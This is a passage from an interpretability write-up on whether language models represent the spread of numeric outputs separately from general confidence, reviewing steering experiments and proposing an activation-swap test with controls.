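In a model with one token per number, flattening the token probabilities has nearly the same effect as widening the distribution over numbers. If the logits follow the logarithm of a normal curve, halving them all doubles the variance and leaves the mean unchanged. An intervention that widens such a model's output could therefore be changing its general confidence rather than a representation of numeric spread.

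### Changing the spread while holding the centre

No published experiment appears to have changed the spread of a language model's numeric output while keeping its centre fixed. In the nearest one, Sarfati and colleagues used series of whole numbers from 0 to 999 and tried to move the centre of Llama-3.2-1B's output distribution from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. They first moved the hidden state in a straight line towards the average state for series with a mean of 700, but the output's spread was far too large by the time its mean reached 500. The output stayed close to the intended distribution when they moved the state along the curve that connects the average states for intermediate means.

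The extra width shows how easily an edit can change the spread by accident. Averaging the scores doesn't always widen the distribution, though. If the scores for 300 and 700 exactly followed the logarithms of normal curves, their average would give a normal distribution around 500 with the original width. The widening may occur because the actual scores fall more slowly than those logarithms in the tails.

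*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with questions about ages in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the model's internal state in a straight line from one age to another made the probability jump between ages that were not neighbours, and sometimes shifted it to unrelated tokens. Moving the state along a fitted curve made the probability pass through the ages in between. This experiment also moved the centre of the distribution.

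In *time2time*, Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) rescaled the hidden states of two time-series models for a calm period in the stock market, so that their mean and standard deviation over time matched those from a crash. The forecasts turned sharply downwards. Because the centre of the forecasts moved so much, the result is weak evidence about whether the models represent spread separately.

A test of spread could begin without any probe. It should use a model that writes one digit per token, such as Llama-2-7B, so that flattening a digit and widening the distribution have different effects:

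1. Find pairs of series with the same number of tokens for which the model's samples have the same median but different IQRs. For example, both medians might be 0.5, with IQRs of 0.1 and 0.3. The first-digit probabilities should match too.
2. Run the model on the narrow series, but replace its hidden states at the last comma, in every layer, with those from the wide series. Leave the states at the input digits unchanged.
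3. Sample 1,000 answers and compare their median and IQR with those from the unedited run. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of the IQR is about 4%, compared with 12% for 100 samples.

If the IQR rises towards 0.3 after the swap while the median stays at 0.5, the model uses something at the comma to set the spread. If nothing changes, the model probably works out the later digits by reading the series again, even if a probe can predict the spread from the comma. Repeating the swap at all positions would test whether the procedure can change the spread at all.

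If the full swap works, the next step is to look for a smaller part of the hidden state that has the same effect. One candidate is the average difference between the states for wide and narrow series with the same median. Another is the direction found by a penalised linear probe, where researchers choose the penalty by intervening on series that they don't use for the final test. Researchers may need a different direction for each centre, because Sarfati and colleagues could not reconstruct the states for all combinations of mean and spread by adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread.

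The edit should also change the IQR by about the requested amount, such as 0.2, without moving the median by more than sampling error. As controls, researchers could make edits of the same size in random directions, and separately flatten the digit probabilities directly until their entropy matches that of the edited run. If either control produced the same distribution of numbers, there would be no reason to attribute the change to a representation of spread.

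The experiment should also copy states in the other direction, from the narrow series into the wide one. Many kinds of damage to a hidden state could make a model less certain and widen the spread of its answers, but damage is much less likely to reduce the IQR from 0.3 to 0.1 and leave the median at 0.5.
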